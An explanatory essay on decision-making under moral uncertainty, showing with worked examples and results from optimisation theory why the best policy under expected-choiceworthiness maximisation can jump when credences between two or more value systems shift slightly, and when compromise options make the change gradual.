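# Why the best policy can jump when credences between value systems shift slightly

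## Background: choosing when unsure which values are right

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what one morally ought to do that remains even when one knows every relevant fact. Philosophers who study it ask how a person should act when several value systems seem credible but recommend different things. One widely defended answer is to score each option under every value system, weight each score by the probability that the system is right, and choose the option with the highest total. Under this rule, a very small change in the probabilities changes the totals only very slightly, but it can switch the choice from the option that is best under one value system to the option that is best under its rival.

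*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives an everyday example of moral uncertainty. Alice has £20, which she could spend on dinner at a pleasant restaurant or on four insecticide-treated bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. She knows exactly what the money would do either way, but she doesn't know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. She therefore can't tell whether she must donate or may go out to dinner, and further research into malaria would not help her. MacAskill and colleagues think this uncertainty is normal, because ethics is hard, thoughtful people disagree about it, and people are overconfident about most things. In experiments cited in the book, subjects who called themselves 98% certain were wrong about 30% of the time.

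A *policy* is a complete plan of action, such as a rule for using all of one's spare money, rather than a single choice such as buying one dinner. A *theory* is a value system that the agent takes seriously. It may be a whole moral system, such as utilitarianism, or a view on one disputed point, such as whether killing is equivalent to letting die. A utility function represents a theory by giving each available policy a number, which is higher for policies that are better according to the theory. The number measures the strength of the reasons for choosing the policy, which much of the literature calls choiceworthiness. The agent's *credence* in a theory is the probability she assigns to that theory being right. With two theories, her credences are p and 1 − p.

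### The rule and the argument for it

The *combined utility* of a policy π is the credence-weighted sum

U(π) = p · u₁(π) + (1 − p) · u₂(π),

where u₁ and u₂ are the two theories' utility functions on a common scale. With more theories the sum has more terms. *Maximising expected choiceworthiness* is the rule that the agent should choose the policy with the highest combined utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, a 2024 entry by Christian Tarsney, Teruji Thomas and William MacAskill, lists Ted Lockhart, Jacob Ross and Andrew Sepielli among the rule's defenders, along with MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord.

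Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, describes a lottery winner who wants to do right by giving much of the money away. The winner has credence 0.4 in an impartial theory, on which a gift to the charity Malaria Consortium is far better than a gift to close relatives. The winner's remaining credence of 0.6 is in a family-centred theory, on which giving to the relatives is slightly better.

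| | Impartial theory (0.4) | Family theory (0.6) | Combined utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give to Malaria Consortium | 1000 | 40 | 0.4 × 1000 + 0.6 × 40 = 424 |
| Give to family | 10 | 60 | 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 60 = 40 |

Under the rule, the winner should give to the charity despite thinking the family theory more likely to be right, because the two gifts differ by 990 on the impartial theory and by only 20 on the family theory. Defenders of the rule see this sensitivity to stakes as a strength, because an act with a 51% chance of being slightly wrong seems better than one with a 49% chance of being an atrocity.

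The main argument for the rule is an analogy with uncertainty about facts, where the standard account is expected utility theory. Under this theory, one multiplies the utility of each possible outcome of an option by its probability, adds the results, and chooses the option with the highest sum. Frank Jackson's example of a doctor, Jill, shows the theory's appeal. Drug A will nearly cure her patient. One of drugs B and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but she cannot find out which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a partial cure a utility of 90, a complete cure 100 and death −100, so drug A has an expected utility of 90 and the other two have 0. Jill should prescribe A, even though she is certain that either B or C would do better.

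*Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (MacAskill and Ord 2018) gives a moral version of Jill's case. Another doctor, Susan, has one vial of medicine and two dying patients, the human Anne and the chimpanzee Charlotte. If Anne gets all of it, she lives with a welfare of 50 and Charlotte dies. If Charlotte gets all of it, she lives with a welfare of 100 and Anne dies. If Susan splits the vial, each lives with a welfare of 49. Susan is sure that she should add up welfare, but she gives equal credence to a theory on which chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing and one on which it counts as much as human welfare. Giving everything to Anne is worth 50 on both theories. Giving everything to Charlotte is worth 0 on the first and 100 on the second, and splitting is worth 49 and 98. Averaged across the two theories, the three options are worth 50, 50 and 73.5. Splitting is slightly wrong on both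 theories, but MacAskill and Ord hold that anything else would be reckless, just as it would be reckless for Jill to gamble on B or C.

A more general argument is that people are uncertain about many kinds of propositions, including necessary, contingent and biological ones, and nobody thinks each kind needs its own decision theory. An exception for moral propositions alone looks arbitrary. MacAskill and Ord use mathematics to answer the objection that a moral theory can't have a 40% chance of being true because it is necessarily true if it is true at all. Whether the thousandth digit of π is a 7 is also a matter of necessity, yet someone who has not worked it out should have a credence of 0.1 that it is, and should pay up to $1 for a bet that returns $10 if so. They also imagine Sophie, who is deciding whether to eat chicken. She thinks it is wrong to eat any animal that is a person, and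 she is unsure whether chickens are persons. She cannot tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience, which is a factual question, or about what it takes to be a person, which is a moral one. If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, she might have good reason to spend heavily on finding out which kind she had, and that seems bizarre.

The analogy supports treating factual and moral uncertainty the same way, so it supports maximisation under moral uncertainty only for someone who already accepts it under factual uncertainty. MacAskill and Ord acknowledge that if a theory that gives extra weight to risk, such as Lara Buchak's, were right for factual uncertainty, they would want to use it for moral uncertainty too.

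The philosophers Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden hold that a person's credences in moral theories have no bearing on what she ought to do, which depends instead on the true moral principles and her beliefs about the facts. Weatherson objects that someone who chooses by such credences cares about rightness as such instead of the things that matter morally. Harman objects that moral ignorance would then become an excuse, and Hedden that the rule requires a comparison between theories that nobody can supply.

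### Why the utilities need rescaling

Hedden's worry starts from the fact that a utility function gives only the order of the policies and the ratios between differences in their value, such as one gap being three times another. Its unit and zero point are arbitrary. If u represents a theory, then so does k · u + c, for any positive number k and any number c, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit readings describe the same temperatures.

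Adding a constant to a theory's utilities doesn't change which option ranks higher. If we add 500 to both of the impartial theory's numbers in the lottery case, the combined utilities become 624 for the charity and 240 for the family, so the charity still leads by 384. Changing the multiplier can reverse the ranking. If we divide the impartial theory's numbers by 100, the two gifts are worth 10 and 0.1. The theory and the winner's credences of 0.4 and 0.6 are unchanged, but the charity now has a combined utility of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 40 = 28 and the family has 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 60 = 36.04. Any divisor above 33 would put the family ahead. As Makins points out, nothing in the theories determines how to calibrate one scale against the other.

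For some pairs of theories, it is hard even to guess at a calibration. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, consider a choice that would halve average wellbeing and quadruple the population. The choice is wrong under average utilitarianism, but refusing it is wrong under total utilitarianism, which counts the sum of wellbeing. Applying the rule requires knowing whether the choice is more wrong on the average view than refusing is on the total view. The rule compares only differences in choiceworthiness across theories, not absolute levels, but even differences require a common unit.

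Using each theory's raw numbers is not neutral either. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher who worked on the problem with Cotton-Barratt, Ord and MacAskill, illustrated this in 2018 with an agent who has 99% credence in average utilitarianism and 1% in total utilitarianism. In an otherwise empty universe, she can create one person with a utility of 2 or a thousand people with a utility of 1 each. With raw numbers, the single person scores 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 2 = 2, and the thousand score 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1000 = 10.99. A theory that the agent thinks is almost certainly false determines her choice because its numbers grow with the population. Makins calls this effect swamping, and notes that it comes from the same sensitivity to stakes that made the rule attractive.

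The agent therefore has to rescale each theory's utility function before she adds it to the others, and the result is the theory's *normalised utility*. There are several ways to rescale, and the choice between them can change which policy ranks highest. One method sets the gap between the best and the worst policy to 1 for every theory. Some value systems have no numbers to rescale. Makins's example is the Ten Commandments, a list of requirements with no measure of how much worse one breach is than another. MacAskill and colleagues propose different rules for such cases. The best policy can jump even when every theory has a well-behaved utility function and the agent has already settled on a common scale.

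### A continuous sum and a discontinuous choice

Armstrong's 2018 work with the three philosophers also noted that the best policy is typically not continuous in the credences, even when the combined utility is. He was considering methods that normalise each theory separately, without regard to the credences or to the other theories. Under such a method the credences enter the combined utility only as weights, so the combined utility of every policy changes continuously with them. *Intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory*, an earlier post of his on the same collaboration, had listed continuity in the credences among the basic axioms for combining utilities. That axiom applies only to the function the agent maximises, so the policy that maximises it can still jump when the credences shift slightly.

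Two theories and two policies are enough to show the effect. Policy A has a normalised utility of 1 on theory 1 and 0 on theory 2, or (1, 0) for short. Policy B has (0, 1). If the agent's credence in theory 1 is p, the combined utility of A is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, and that of B is 1 − p.

| Credence in theory 1 | Combined utility of A | Combined utility of B | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.51 | B |
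| 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.49 | A |

Each combined utility changes by 0.02 between the two rows, but the agent switches from B to A, so its payoff on theory 1 rises from 0 to 1 and its payoff on theory 2 falls from 1 to 0. The switch is just as large when the credence changes less, such as from 0.4999 to 0.5001. A *jump* is a change in the chosen policy that does not shrink to nothing as the change in credence does. The *threshold credence*, written p*, is the credence at which two policies tie and the best policy switches. Here p* is 0.5. Since the two theories mirror each other, all the normalisation methods that Armstrong compared agree on this threshold.

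Alice's case illustrates how a jump could affect someone's life. Suppose that, according to theory 1, her spare money should go to herself and the people close to her, while according to theory 2, distant strangers have a stronger claim to it. Suppose also that she has only two policies, to keep all of it for herself and those close to her from now on or to give it all away, with the payoffs of A and B respectively. With a credence of 0.49 in theory 1 she should give everything, and with a credence of 0.51 she should give nothing. One persuasive essay might shift her credence that much. She may not be able to tell whether her credence is above or below one half, and MacAskill and colleagues, who write credences as numbers for convenience, do not assume that anybody has such precise ones. In reality Alice could also give half, and whether that option would make the switch less abrupt depends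 on how good half measures are according to each theory.

Neither theory's values change when the best policy switches between 0.49 and 0.51. Policy A is worth 1 on theory 1 and 0 on theory 2 at both credences. B has the higher combined utility at 0.49 and A has it at 0.51, so an agent who follows the rule would be making a mistake if she didn't switch. Armstrong's claim also allows for large changes in credence that don't affect what the agent does. In the example, A remains the best policy as the credence rises from 0.60 to 0.90, a change fifteen times as large as the one from 0.49 to 0.51.

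## What changes smoothly with the credences and what does not

When an agent maximises expected choiceworthiness, her credence in theory 1 affects five things: the combined utility of each policy, the highest combined utility she can attain, the set of policies that attain it, the policy she selects from that set, and that policy's payoff on each theory. Some of these are continuous in the credence, which means that a small enough change in credence changes them by as little as one likes. The others can jump. The table shows all five for the two-policy example in Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, where policy A has payoffs of (1, 0) and policy B has (0, 1).

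| | In the two-policy example | Continuous in p? |
|---|---|---|
| Combined utility of a given policy | p for A, 1 − p for B | Yes |
| Best attainable value, V(p) | The larger of p and 1 − p | Yes, but with a kink at 0.5 |
| Set of best policies | B alone below 0.5, a tie at 0.5, A alone above | In one sense but not in another |
| Policy selected | B below 0.5, A above | No |
| Payoff on each theory | (0, 1) below 0.5, (1, 0) above | No |

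### Where two policies tie

Suppose policy a is better than policy b according to theory 1, and b is better than a according to theory 2. Let Δu = u₁(a) − u₁(b) be the size of a's advantage on theory 1, and let Δv = u₂(b) − u₂(a) be the size of b's advantage on theory 2. Both are positive. Choosing a instead of b gains Δu on a theory with weight p and loses Δv on a theory with weight 1 − p, so the difference in combined utility is

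U(a) − U(b) = p · Δu − (1 − p) · Δv = p · (Δu + Δv) − Δv.

The difference is zero at the threshold credence,

p* = Δv / (Δu + Δv).

Below p* the agent should choose b, and above it she should choose a. The threshold is 0.5 when the two advantages are equal, as they are for A and B, and lower when more is at stake on theory 1. For the lottery winner choosing between the charity and relatives, the two advantages are 990 and 20, so on those scales p* is 20/1010, or about 0.02. The winner should therefore give to the relatives only with a credence below about 2% in the impartial theory. If a were better than b on both theories, no credence would favour b, so there would be no threshold.

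At the threshold, p* · Δu equals (1 − p*) · Δv. Switching from b to a raises the payoff on theory 1 by Δu and lowers the payoff on theory 2 by Δv, but these changes cancel when each is weighted by the credence in its theory. Both payoffs can therefore change a great deal while the combined utility stays the same. The combined utility of a minus that of b is (Δu + Δv) · (p − p*), which is small when p is close to p*, so an agent who chooses the worse policy there loses little combined utility.

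### The best attainable value

Let V(p) be the highest combined utility of any available policy when the credence in theory 1 is p. If we plot one policy's combined utility against p, we get a straight line from u₂ at p = 0, where the agent is certain of theory 2, to u₁ at p = 1. If we draw this line for every policy, V(p) is the height of the highest line at each p. The graph of V is called the upper envelope of the lines.

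Susan, a doctor with one vial of medicine, can give it all to the human Anne, give it all to the chimpanzee Charlotte, or split it between them. Let p be her credence in the theory on which chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing. The combined utility of each policy is linear in p: 50 for giving everything to Anne, 100 − 100p for giving everything to Charlotte, and 49p + 98(1 − p), or 98 − 49p, for splitting. Splitting is better than giving everything to Charlotte by 49 on that theory and worse by 2 on the other, so Susan should switch from Charlotte to splitting when p reaches 2/51, or about 0.04. Giving everything to Anne is better than splitting by 1 on the first theory and worse by 48 on the other, so she should switch to Anne when p reaches 48/49, or about 0.98.

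| Credence that chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing | Best policy | Slope of V | Payoff if it counts for nothing | Payoff if it counts equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.04 | Everything to Charlotte | −100 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.04 to 0.98 | Split the vial | −49 | 49 | 98 |
| Above 0.98 | Everything to Anne | 0 | 50 | 50 |

V falls from 100 at p = 0 to 50 at the second threshold and stays at 50 after that. It has no jumps, because the two lines that cross at each threshold have the same height there. Its slope changes suddenly at each threshold, by Δu + Δv, making a kink in the graph. If all normalised utilities lie between 0 and 1, changing p by 0.01 changes the height of each line by at most 0.01, so V, the height of the highest line, also changes by at most 0.01.

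The graph also shows how the payoffs can jump when V does not. If we extend the line that is on top at Susan's current credence to both edges of the graph, its height at p = 1 is her policy's payoff on the theory that ignores chimpanzees, and its height at p = 0 is the payoff on the other theory. At a kink, a line with a different slope becomes the top one. The two lines cross there, so V does not jump, but their heights at the edges differ. At a credence of 0.04, for example, the payoffs change from (0, 100) to (49, 98) while V stays at about 96.

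An upper envelope of straight lines is always convex, which means that it never rises above the straight line joining two of its points. The slope of V therefore never decreases as p rises. At every switch, the payoff on theory 1 goes up and the payoff on theory 2 goes down, and a policy that has stopped being best doesn't become best again at a higher credence. Convexity also means that the value of moral knowledge is never negative. At p = 0.5, Susan's best policy is to split the vial, which has a combined utility of 73.5. If she could find out which theory was right before deciding, she would have an even chance of getting 50 or 100, for an average of 75, so finding out would be worth 1.5 to her.

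All of this also applies to uncertainty about facts. Researchers in artificial intelligence and control theory use partially observable Markov decision processes to model an agent who must act repeatedly without knowing the true state of the world. *Perseus* (2011), which presents an algorithm for such problems, writes the value of a belief as the highest of a finite set of linear functions, each attached to an action. Each function is highest in its own region of beliefs, and the value has that function's slope there. The kinks and switches therefore come from choosing the highest of several quantities that are linear in a probability, whether the uncertainty is about ethics or about facts.

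### The set of best policies

For most credences one policy is best, but at a threshold several are, so we need to ask how the set of best policies changes with p. Claude Berge proved the standard result about this in 1959. *Berge's Maximum Theorem for Noncompact Image Sets* (Feinberg, Kasyanov and Voorneveld, 2013) states it in its usual form, then extends it to a wider range of menus.

Berge's theorem requires the quantity that the agent maximises to change continuously with the policy and with the credence. It also requires her menu of policies to be compact and not to change abruptly with the credence. Roughly, a menu is compact if it is bounded and contains every policy that its members approach as a limit. If Alice could give away any sum below £20 but not £20 itself, and giving more were always better, her menu would not be compact and she would have no best policy. Every finite menu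 is compact. If both conditions hold, V(p) is continuous and the set of best policies is upper hemicontinuous.

The condition on changes in the menu is easy to meet under moral uncertainty, since doubts about ethics don't normally change what a person can do. The theorem also covers cases where utilities curve or the menu is infinite, which a few straight lines can't fully describe.

*Hemicontinuity* is a version of continuity for sets. It has two parts because a set can change abruptly by gaining members or by losing them.

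- The set of best policies is *upper hemicontinuous* at a credence if a slight move away from that credence never makes a policy best that is far from all those that were best before. Formally, any open set that contains all the policies that are best at p₀ also contains all the policies that are best at credences close enough to p₀.
- The set is *lower hemicontinuous* at a credence if a slight move away never removes a best policy without leaving another best policy close to it. Formally, any open set that contains at least one policy that is best at p₀ also contains at least one that is best at each credence close enough to p₀.

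Salas (2025), in *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization*, and Feinberg and colleagues use the word "semicontinuous" for the same two properties.

The set of best policies is always upper hemicontinuous at p*. With a finite menu, this holds because any policy that is not best at p* is worse than the best ones by some positive amount. Combined utilities change continuously with the credences, so that policy is still not best at credences close enough to p*. Lower hemicontinuity fails, however. Only b is best just below p*, both a and b are best at p*, and only a is best just above it. The set is therefore not lower hemicontinuous at p*, since a is best there but neither a nor any policy near it is best at slightly lower credences.

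Allowing the agent to randomise doesn't repair this. A mixed policy follows a with some probability y and b with probability 1 − y. If each theory values a mixed policy by its expected utility, the combined utility is

U(b) + y · (Δu + Δv) · (p − p*).

When p is below p*, the last term is negative for any positive y, so the agent should set y to 0. When p is above p*, she should set y to 1. At p*, the last term is zero whatever y is, so every mixture of a and b is optimal. As p rises through p*, the set of best values of y therefore changes from 0 alone to the whole interval from 0 to 1, and then to 1 alone. Salas gives an almost identical problem, in which a decision-maker picks y between 0 and 1 to minimise −xy, and the set of solutions changes in the same way as x rises through zero. V is continuous throughout, but the 50:50 mixture is optimal only at p*.

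### Selecting one policy

The agent must act on one policy, so she also needs a rule for ties, but no such rule makes her choice continuous at p*. Suppose that at p* she follows a with probability y*. She follows a with probability 0 at every credence just below p* and with probability 1 at every credence just above it, so continuity would require y* to be both 0 and 1. The jump comes immediately above p* if she chooses b in a tie, and immediately below p* if she chooses a. If she tosses a coin, there are two jumps of half the size, one on each side.

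The rule for ties can still matter to other people. Salas studies bilevel optimisation, in which a leader makes a decision knowing that a follower will respond with whatever is best for the follower. Imagine a charity that wants to persuade Alice to give all her spare money away, while shifting her credence as little as possible. If Alice breaks ties in favour of giving, the charity should bring her exactly to the threshold. If she breaks them in favour of keeping the money, the charity has to bring her past the threshold, and it has no best plan, because a smaller shift past the threshold would always have worked too. Salas calls the first assumption about ties optimistic and the second pessimistic, and his example has a solution only under the optimistic one.

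### Any rule for a finite menu must jump

When the menu is finite and the rule must pick a single unmixed policy, no rule, whether or not it maximises, can take the agent from b to a gradually. The argument depends only on what it means for a choice to be continuous.

If a continuous rule assigns one policy from a finite menu to each credence between 0 and 1, then it makes the same choice throughout some small interval around every credence. This holds for any way of measuring the distance between policies. Because the menu is finite, there is a smallest distance, d, between two different policies. Continuity at a given credence means that at all credences close enough to it, the rule picks a policy less than d away from the original one. No different policy is that close, so the rule picks the same policy.

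Suppose that the choice changes at some point as p rises from 0, and let c be the furthest point up to which it stays the same. The rule makes a single choice throughout a small interval around c. That interval includes credences where the choice is still the one made at 0, so the rule makes that choice throughout the interval. If c is below 1, the choice stays the same just above c, which contradicts the definition of c. If c is 1, the choice at 1 is also the one made at 0, so the choice never changes. A continuous rule therefore picks the same policy at every credence.

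A rule that picks one unmixed policy from a finite menu must therefore jump somewhere if it picks differently at p = 0 and p = 1. Most plausible rules do so when the theories disagree, since an agent who is certain of a theory should presumably choose a policy that is best according to that theory. If, instead of maximising, an agent ignores the stakes and acts on whichever theory is more probable, its choice jumps at a credence of 0.5. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, attributes some unstable behaviour in language models to the same cause, because a model trained by reinforcement learning chooses each word or word fragment from a finite vocabulary.

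The argument shows that there is a jump, but not that the jump is large. If Alice can give any whole number of pounds from 0 to 20, a rule could raise her gift by £1 at a time as her credence in the stronger obligation rose. Each £1 step is still a jump, but too small to trouble anyone. The switch from giving nothing to giving everything is troubling because it skips all the sums in between, and whether maximisation skips them depends on the payoffs. A rule can avoid jumps altogether only if it uses mixed policies, chooses from an infinite menu, or makes the same choice at both ends of the credence range.

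### Ties without jumps

A tie between two policies can produce a jump only if they tie for the highest combined utility. In Susan's case, giving everything to Anne ties with giving everything to Charlotte at p = 0.5, but splitting the vial beats both, so she splits it on both sides of that credence.

Even a tie for first place can be harmless. Suppose that Alice can support either of two charities that are equally good according to theory 1 and also equally good according to theory 2. The charities tie at every credence, so she can always support the same one. If she did switch, the policy selected would jump, but the payoffs on the two theories would stay the same and V would have no kink. A tie at an endpoint of the scale can also be harmless. Policies with payoffs of (1, 1) and (0, 1) tie only at p = 0, where the agent gives no weight to the theory on which they differ. If she picks the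 first policy there too, her choice never changes.

With two theories, suppose two policies with different payoffs tie for first place at a credence p* strictly between 0 and 1. Their lines have different slopes, so they cross at p*, and each policy is worse than the other on one side. An agent whose credence rises past p* must therefore switch policies, but one whose credence only reaches p* and then falls back need not.

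Xu has a more general result for reinforcement learning: any tie between finitely many optimal actions makes the choice of a single action discontinuous in the reward function. He allows any small change to the reward function, including one that favours just one of the tied actions. A change in credence, by contrast, can't break a tie between two charities that have the same payoffs on both theories, since it changes their combined utilities by the same amount.

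### Three theories

When the agent considers three theories, her credences are three numbers that add up to 1. Each combination is a point in a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty in one theory, each edge for zero credence in one theory, and the centre for equal credence in all three.

Suppose there are four policies. A has a payoff of 1 on theory 1 and 0 on the other two theories, and B and C have the same payoffs for theories 2 and 3 respectively. D is a compromise with a payoff of 0.5 on every theory. The combined utility of A, B or C then equals the credence in its theory, while D's is 0.5 everywhere in the triangle of credences. A, B or C is therefore best where the credence in its theory is above one half, and D is best everywhere else. Lines joining the midpoints of the triangle's edges separate these regions into four smaller triangles of equal size, with D's in the middle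 and the other three at the corners.

The boundaries are straight because the difference in combined utility between two policies is linear in the credences, as it was with two theories. The points where two policies tie therefore form a straight line, with one policy better on each side. A policy's region is the part of the triangle that lies on the side of each of its lines where that policy is better. Bachtler (2026), in *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation*, proves general versions of results that specialists had long taken for granted, including that the weights at which a given option is optimal form a convex and compact region, and that two such regions can meet only in a common face, such as a shared edge or corner. His options have costs to minimise instead of utilities to maximise, but changing the signs converts one problem into the other. In the example, A's region shares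 an edge with D's and only a corner with B's. *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015) describes the same division for beliefs about the state of the world, with a single optimal action in each region.

Because the regions are convex, an agent whose credences move along a straight path passes through each policy's region at most once. However, the jumps she makes between two theories can depend on her credence in a third. Suppose she has no credence in theory 3 and gradually moves from certainty in theory 1 to certainty in theory 2. She travels along an edge of the triangle and switches from A to B at the midpoint, where D ties with both. Now suppose she keeps a credence of 0.2 in theory 3 and moves the remaining 0.8 from theory 1 to theory 2. She follows A until her credence in theory 1 has fallen to 0.5, then D until her credence in theory 2 has risen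 to 0.5, and finally B. Her credence in theory 3 replaces one switch between extremes with two switches of half the size, even though she never acts on theory 3 alone.

With a third theory, two policies can also stay tied as the credences change. If the agent keeps her credence in theory 1 at exactly 0.5 and moves the other half from theory 2 to theory 3, her credences remain on the boundary between A's region and D's. The two policies have different payoffs on every theory, but they tie throughout the shift, so she can keep following A.

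### The von Neumann–Morgenstern continuity axiom

Expected utility theory, in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's version, has an axiom about preferences between lotteries that is also called continuity. Whenever an agent prefers outcome A to B and B to C, the axiom requires that for some probability q, strictly between 0 and 1, she is indifferent between getting B for certain and a lottery that gives her A with probability q and C otherwise. The axiom therefore rules out any outcome so bad that she would refuse every chance of it, however small, in exchange for a slightly better result.

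An agent can satisfy this axiom and still have her best choice jump. Jill, the doctor, can prescribe drug A, the partial cure, or gamble on drug B. If q is the probability that drug B is the cure, prescribing it has an expected utility of 100q − 100(1 − q), or 200q − 100. This equals drug A's 90 when q is 0.95, so Jill is indifferent between the drugs there, as the axiom requires. If the evidence for drug B gradually improved, her prescription should jump from A to B at this point of indifference. She should still prescribe A when q is 0.94, but B when it is 0.96.

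Rejecting the axiom would not make choices gradual. Some people reject it for outcomes such as death, because they think that no slight improvement is worth any risk of dying for someone who is already doing well. Defenders can reply that people do cross a road to pick up a banknote. But a doctor who would accept no risk of death for a complete cure would still switch abruptly, prescribing drug A at every probability below 1 and drug B only at 1. Similarly, an agent who followed theory 1 whenever she had any credence in it would switch as soon as her credence rose above zero. In both cases the switch happens at an end of the scale, but it is just as abrupt.

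## When the best policy moves gradually: the shape of the attainable payoffs

Alice could give away half of her spare money instead of all or none of it. Whether she should ever do so under the rule depends on how good giving half is according to each theory. On a graph, each policy is a point (u, v), where u is its payoff on theory 1 and v is its payoff on theory 2. The *attainable payoffs* are all the points that the available policies can produce. The *frontier* is the upper right edge of this set, made up of the points where neither payoff can be raised without lowering the other.

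Policies with the same combined utility c lie on the line p · u + (1 − p) · v = c, with slope −p/(1 − p). Raising c moves the line up and to the right without tilting it, so the best policy is at the last attainable point the line touches as it moves outward. At p = 0.5 the slope is −1, because a unit on one theory counts as much as a unit on the other. At p = 0.9 the slope is −9, so the agent should accept a loss of up to 9 on theory 2 for a gain of 1 on theory 1. As p rises, the line gets steeper and the point it last touches moves down and to the right.

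Susan's three ways of using her vial give the points (0, 100) for Charlotte, (49, 98) for splitting and (50, 50) for Anne. The segment from the first point to the second has slope −2/49. The sliding line matches this slope when p/(1 − p) = 2/49, so Susan should start splitting the vial at p = 2/51. The segment from splitting to Anne has slope −48, which gives the other threshold, p = 48/49. In general, a segment with slope −s gives threshold odds of p/(1 − p) = s, or a credence of s/(1 + s).

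### Mixing policies

A mixed policy's payoff on each theory is a weighted average of the payoffs of the policies in the mixture, so a mixture of two policies lies on the straight line between their points. If A is at (1, 0) and B is at (0, 1), following A with probability 0.3 and B otherwise gives (0.3, 0.7). Mixtures of three or more policies fill in the area between their points. The points for all mixed and unmixed policies form the *convex hull* of the original points, which is the region enclosed by a rubber band stretched around pins at those points.

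Mixing never raises the highest attainable combined utility, because an average can't be higher than the largest number in it, but it does show why some compromises are never best. Suppose a third policy, E, has payoffs of (0.45, 0.45). If the agent can't randomise, E is on the frontier, since A is worse than E on theory 2 and B is worse than E on theory 1. But E has a combined utility of 0.45 at every credence, and the better of A and B always has at least 0.5. In the graph, E lies in a dent between A and B, so a straight line sliding outward passes E before it reaches the farther of A and B. If the agent can randomise, a 50:50 mixture of A and B gives (0.5, 0.5), which is better than E on both theories.

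*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) illustrates the same problem with a bandit, a standard model in which an agent chooses one of several options, like the arms of a slot machine. When the agent must choose a single arm, maximising a weighted sum misses some arms on the frontier. When it can mix arms, the frontier has no dents. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that the attainable payoffs are convex for policies whose choices depend only on the current situation, and infers that any point on the frontier can be recovered with some set of weights. For many points, though, those weights only make the point tie for best. A mixture of A and B, for example, is best only at their threshold credence, where it ties with both.

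### Corners, flat stretches and curves

How the best policy responds to a change in credence depends on the shape of the frontier near the point where the line touches it.

- At a corner, the line can tilt through a range of slopes without touching anything else, so one policy stays best over a range of credences.
- Along a flat stretch, the line touches every point at a single credence. At a slightly lower credence it touches only the upper end, and at a slightly higher one only the lower end. The payoffs jump from one end to the other, however long the stretch is.
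- Along a curve that bulges outward, the line touches one point at a time, and the point slides along the curve as the line tilts.

Suppose the frontier is a quarter circle of radius 1, from (0, 1) to (1, 0). The best payoffs are then p and 1 − p, each divided by √(p² + (1 − p)²). At a credence of 0.49 they are (0.693, 0.721), and at 0.51 they are (0.721, 0.693). With only A and B, the same shift in credence changes each payoff by 1. Here it changes each by less than 0.03, and a smaller shift would change them even less.

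The payoffs are continuous because the best point is unique at every credence. The set of best points is upper hemicontinuous, which is the same as ordinary continuity when the set always has exactly one member. Xu similarly proves that in reinforcement learning, the optimal policy is continuous at a reward function if the optimal action is unique for that function and for all those close to it. With two theories, a frontier with no straight stretches guarantees a unique best point at every credence strictly between 0 and 1. This guarantees continuity only for payoffs, so an agent could still switch between two policies with the same payoffs, though the switch would make no difference on either theory.

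The shape of the frontier also determines the shape of V(p), the best attainable value. The slope of V at credence p is u − v for the policy that is best at p. A corner of the frontier therefore produces a straight piece of V, a flat stretch produces a kink, and a curved stretch produces a smooth bend.

### Armstrong's robot

Stuart Armstrong's *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019) uses a robot to compare flat and rounded frontiers. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The robot can stay put or move one square left or right each turn. According to theory 1, each turn in the left-hand square, L, is worth 1 and nothing else matters. According to theory 2, the same is true of the right-hand square, R. With a credence of 50.1% in theory 1, the robot should go to L and stay there forever, even though theory 2 is almost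 as probable. (Armstrong argues that both theories could endorse this policy before anyone knew which would be the more probable.)

If we ignore the initial travel time and count the average payoff per turn, staying in L gives (1, 0) and staying in R gives (0, 1). The robot could also alternate between them, but each crossing takes it through a central square that is worth nothing. If it turned back as soon as it reached each end, it would spend a quarter of its turns in L, a quarter in R and half in the centre, which gives (0.25, 0.25). Longer stays would bring it closer to (0.5, 0.5). Tossing a coin at the start to choose a side would give (0.5, 0.5) on average. Neither method gets beyond the straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0), so the frontier is flat and each of the robot's payoffs jumps by 1 at p = 0.5.

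Armstrong then adds two compromise squares. LR is worth 0.7 on theory 1 and 0.5 on theory 2, and RL is worth 0.5 and 0.7. Both points lie well outside the straight line, so the frontier now has four corners joined by three straight segments. For each segment, the formula p* = Δv/(Δu + Δv) gives the credence at which the robot should switch from one end to the other.

- From R to RL, the payoff on theory 1 rises by 0.5 and the payoff on theory 2 falls by 0.3, so p* = 0.3/0.8 = 0.375.
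- From RL to LR, the changes are 0.2 and 0.2, so p* = 0.2/0.4 = 0.5.
- From LR to L, the changes are 0.3 and 0.5, so p* = 0.5/0.8 = 0.625.

| Credence in theory 1 | Best square | Payoff on theory 1 | Payoff on theory 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.375 | R | 0 | 1 |
| 0.375 to 0.5 | RL | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 to 0.625 | LR | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Above 0.625 | L | 1 | 0 |

At 50.1%, the robot should now stay in LR, where its combined utility is about 0.60, compared with 0.501 in L. One large jump has become three smaller ones, and the switch at p = 0.5 changes the payoff on each theory by only 0.2. The compromises don't have to be very good to have this effect, since any square worth more than 0.5 on both theories would beat both L and R at p = 0.5.

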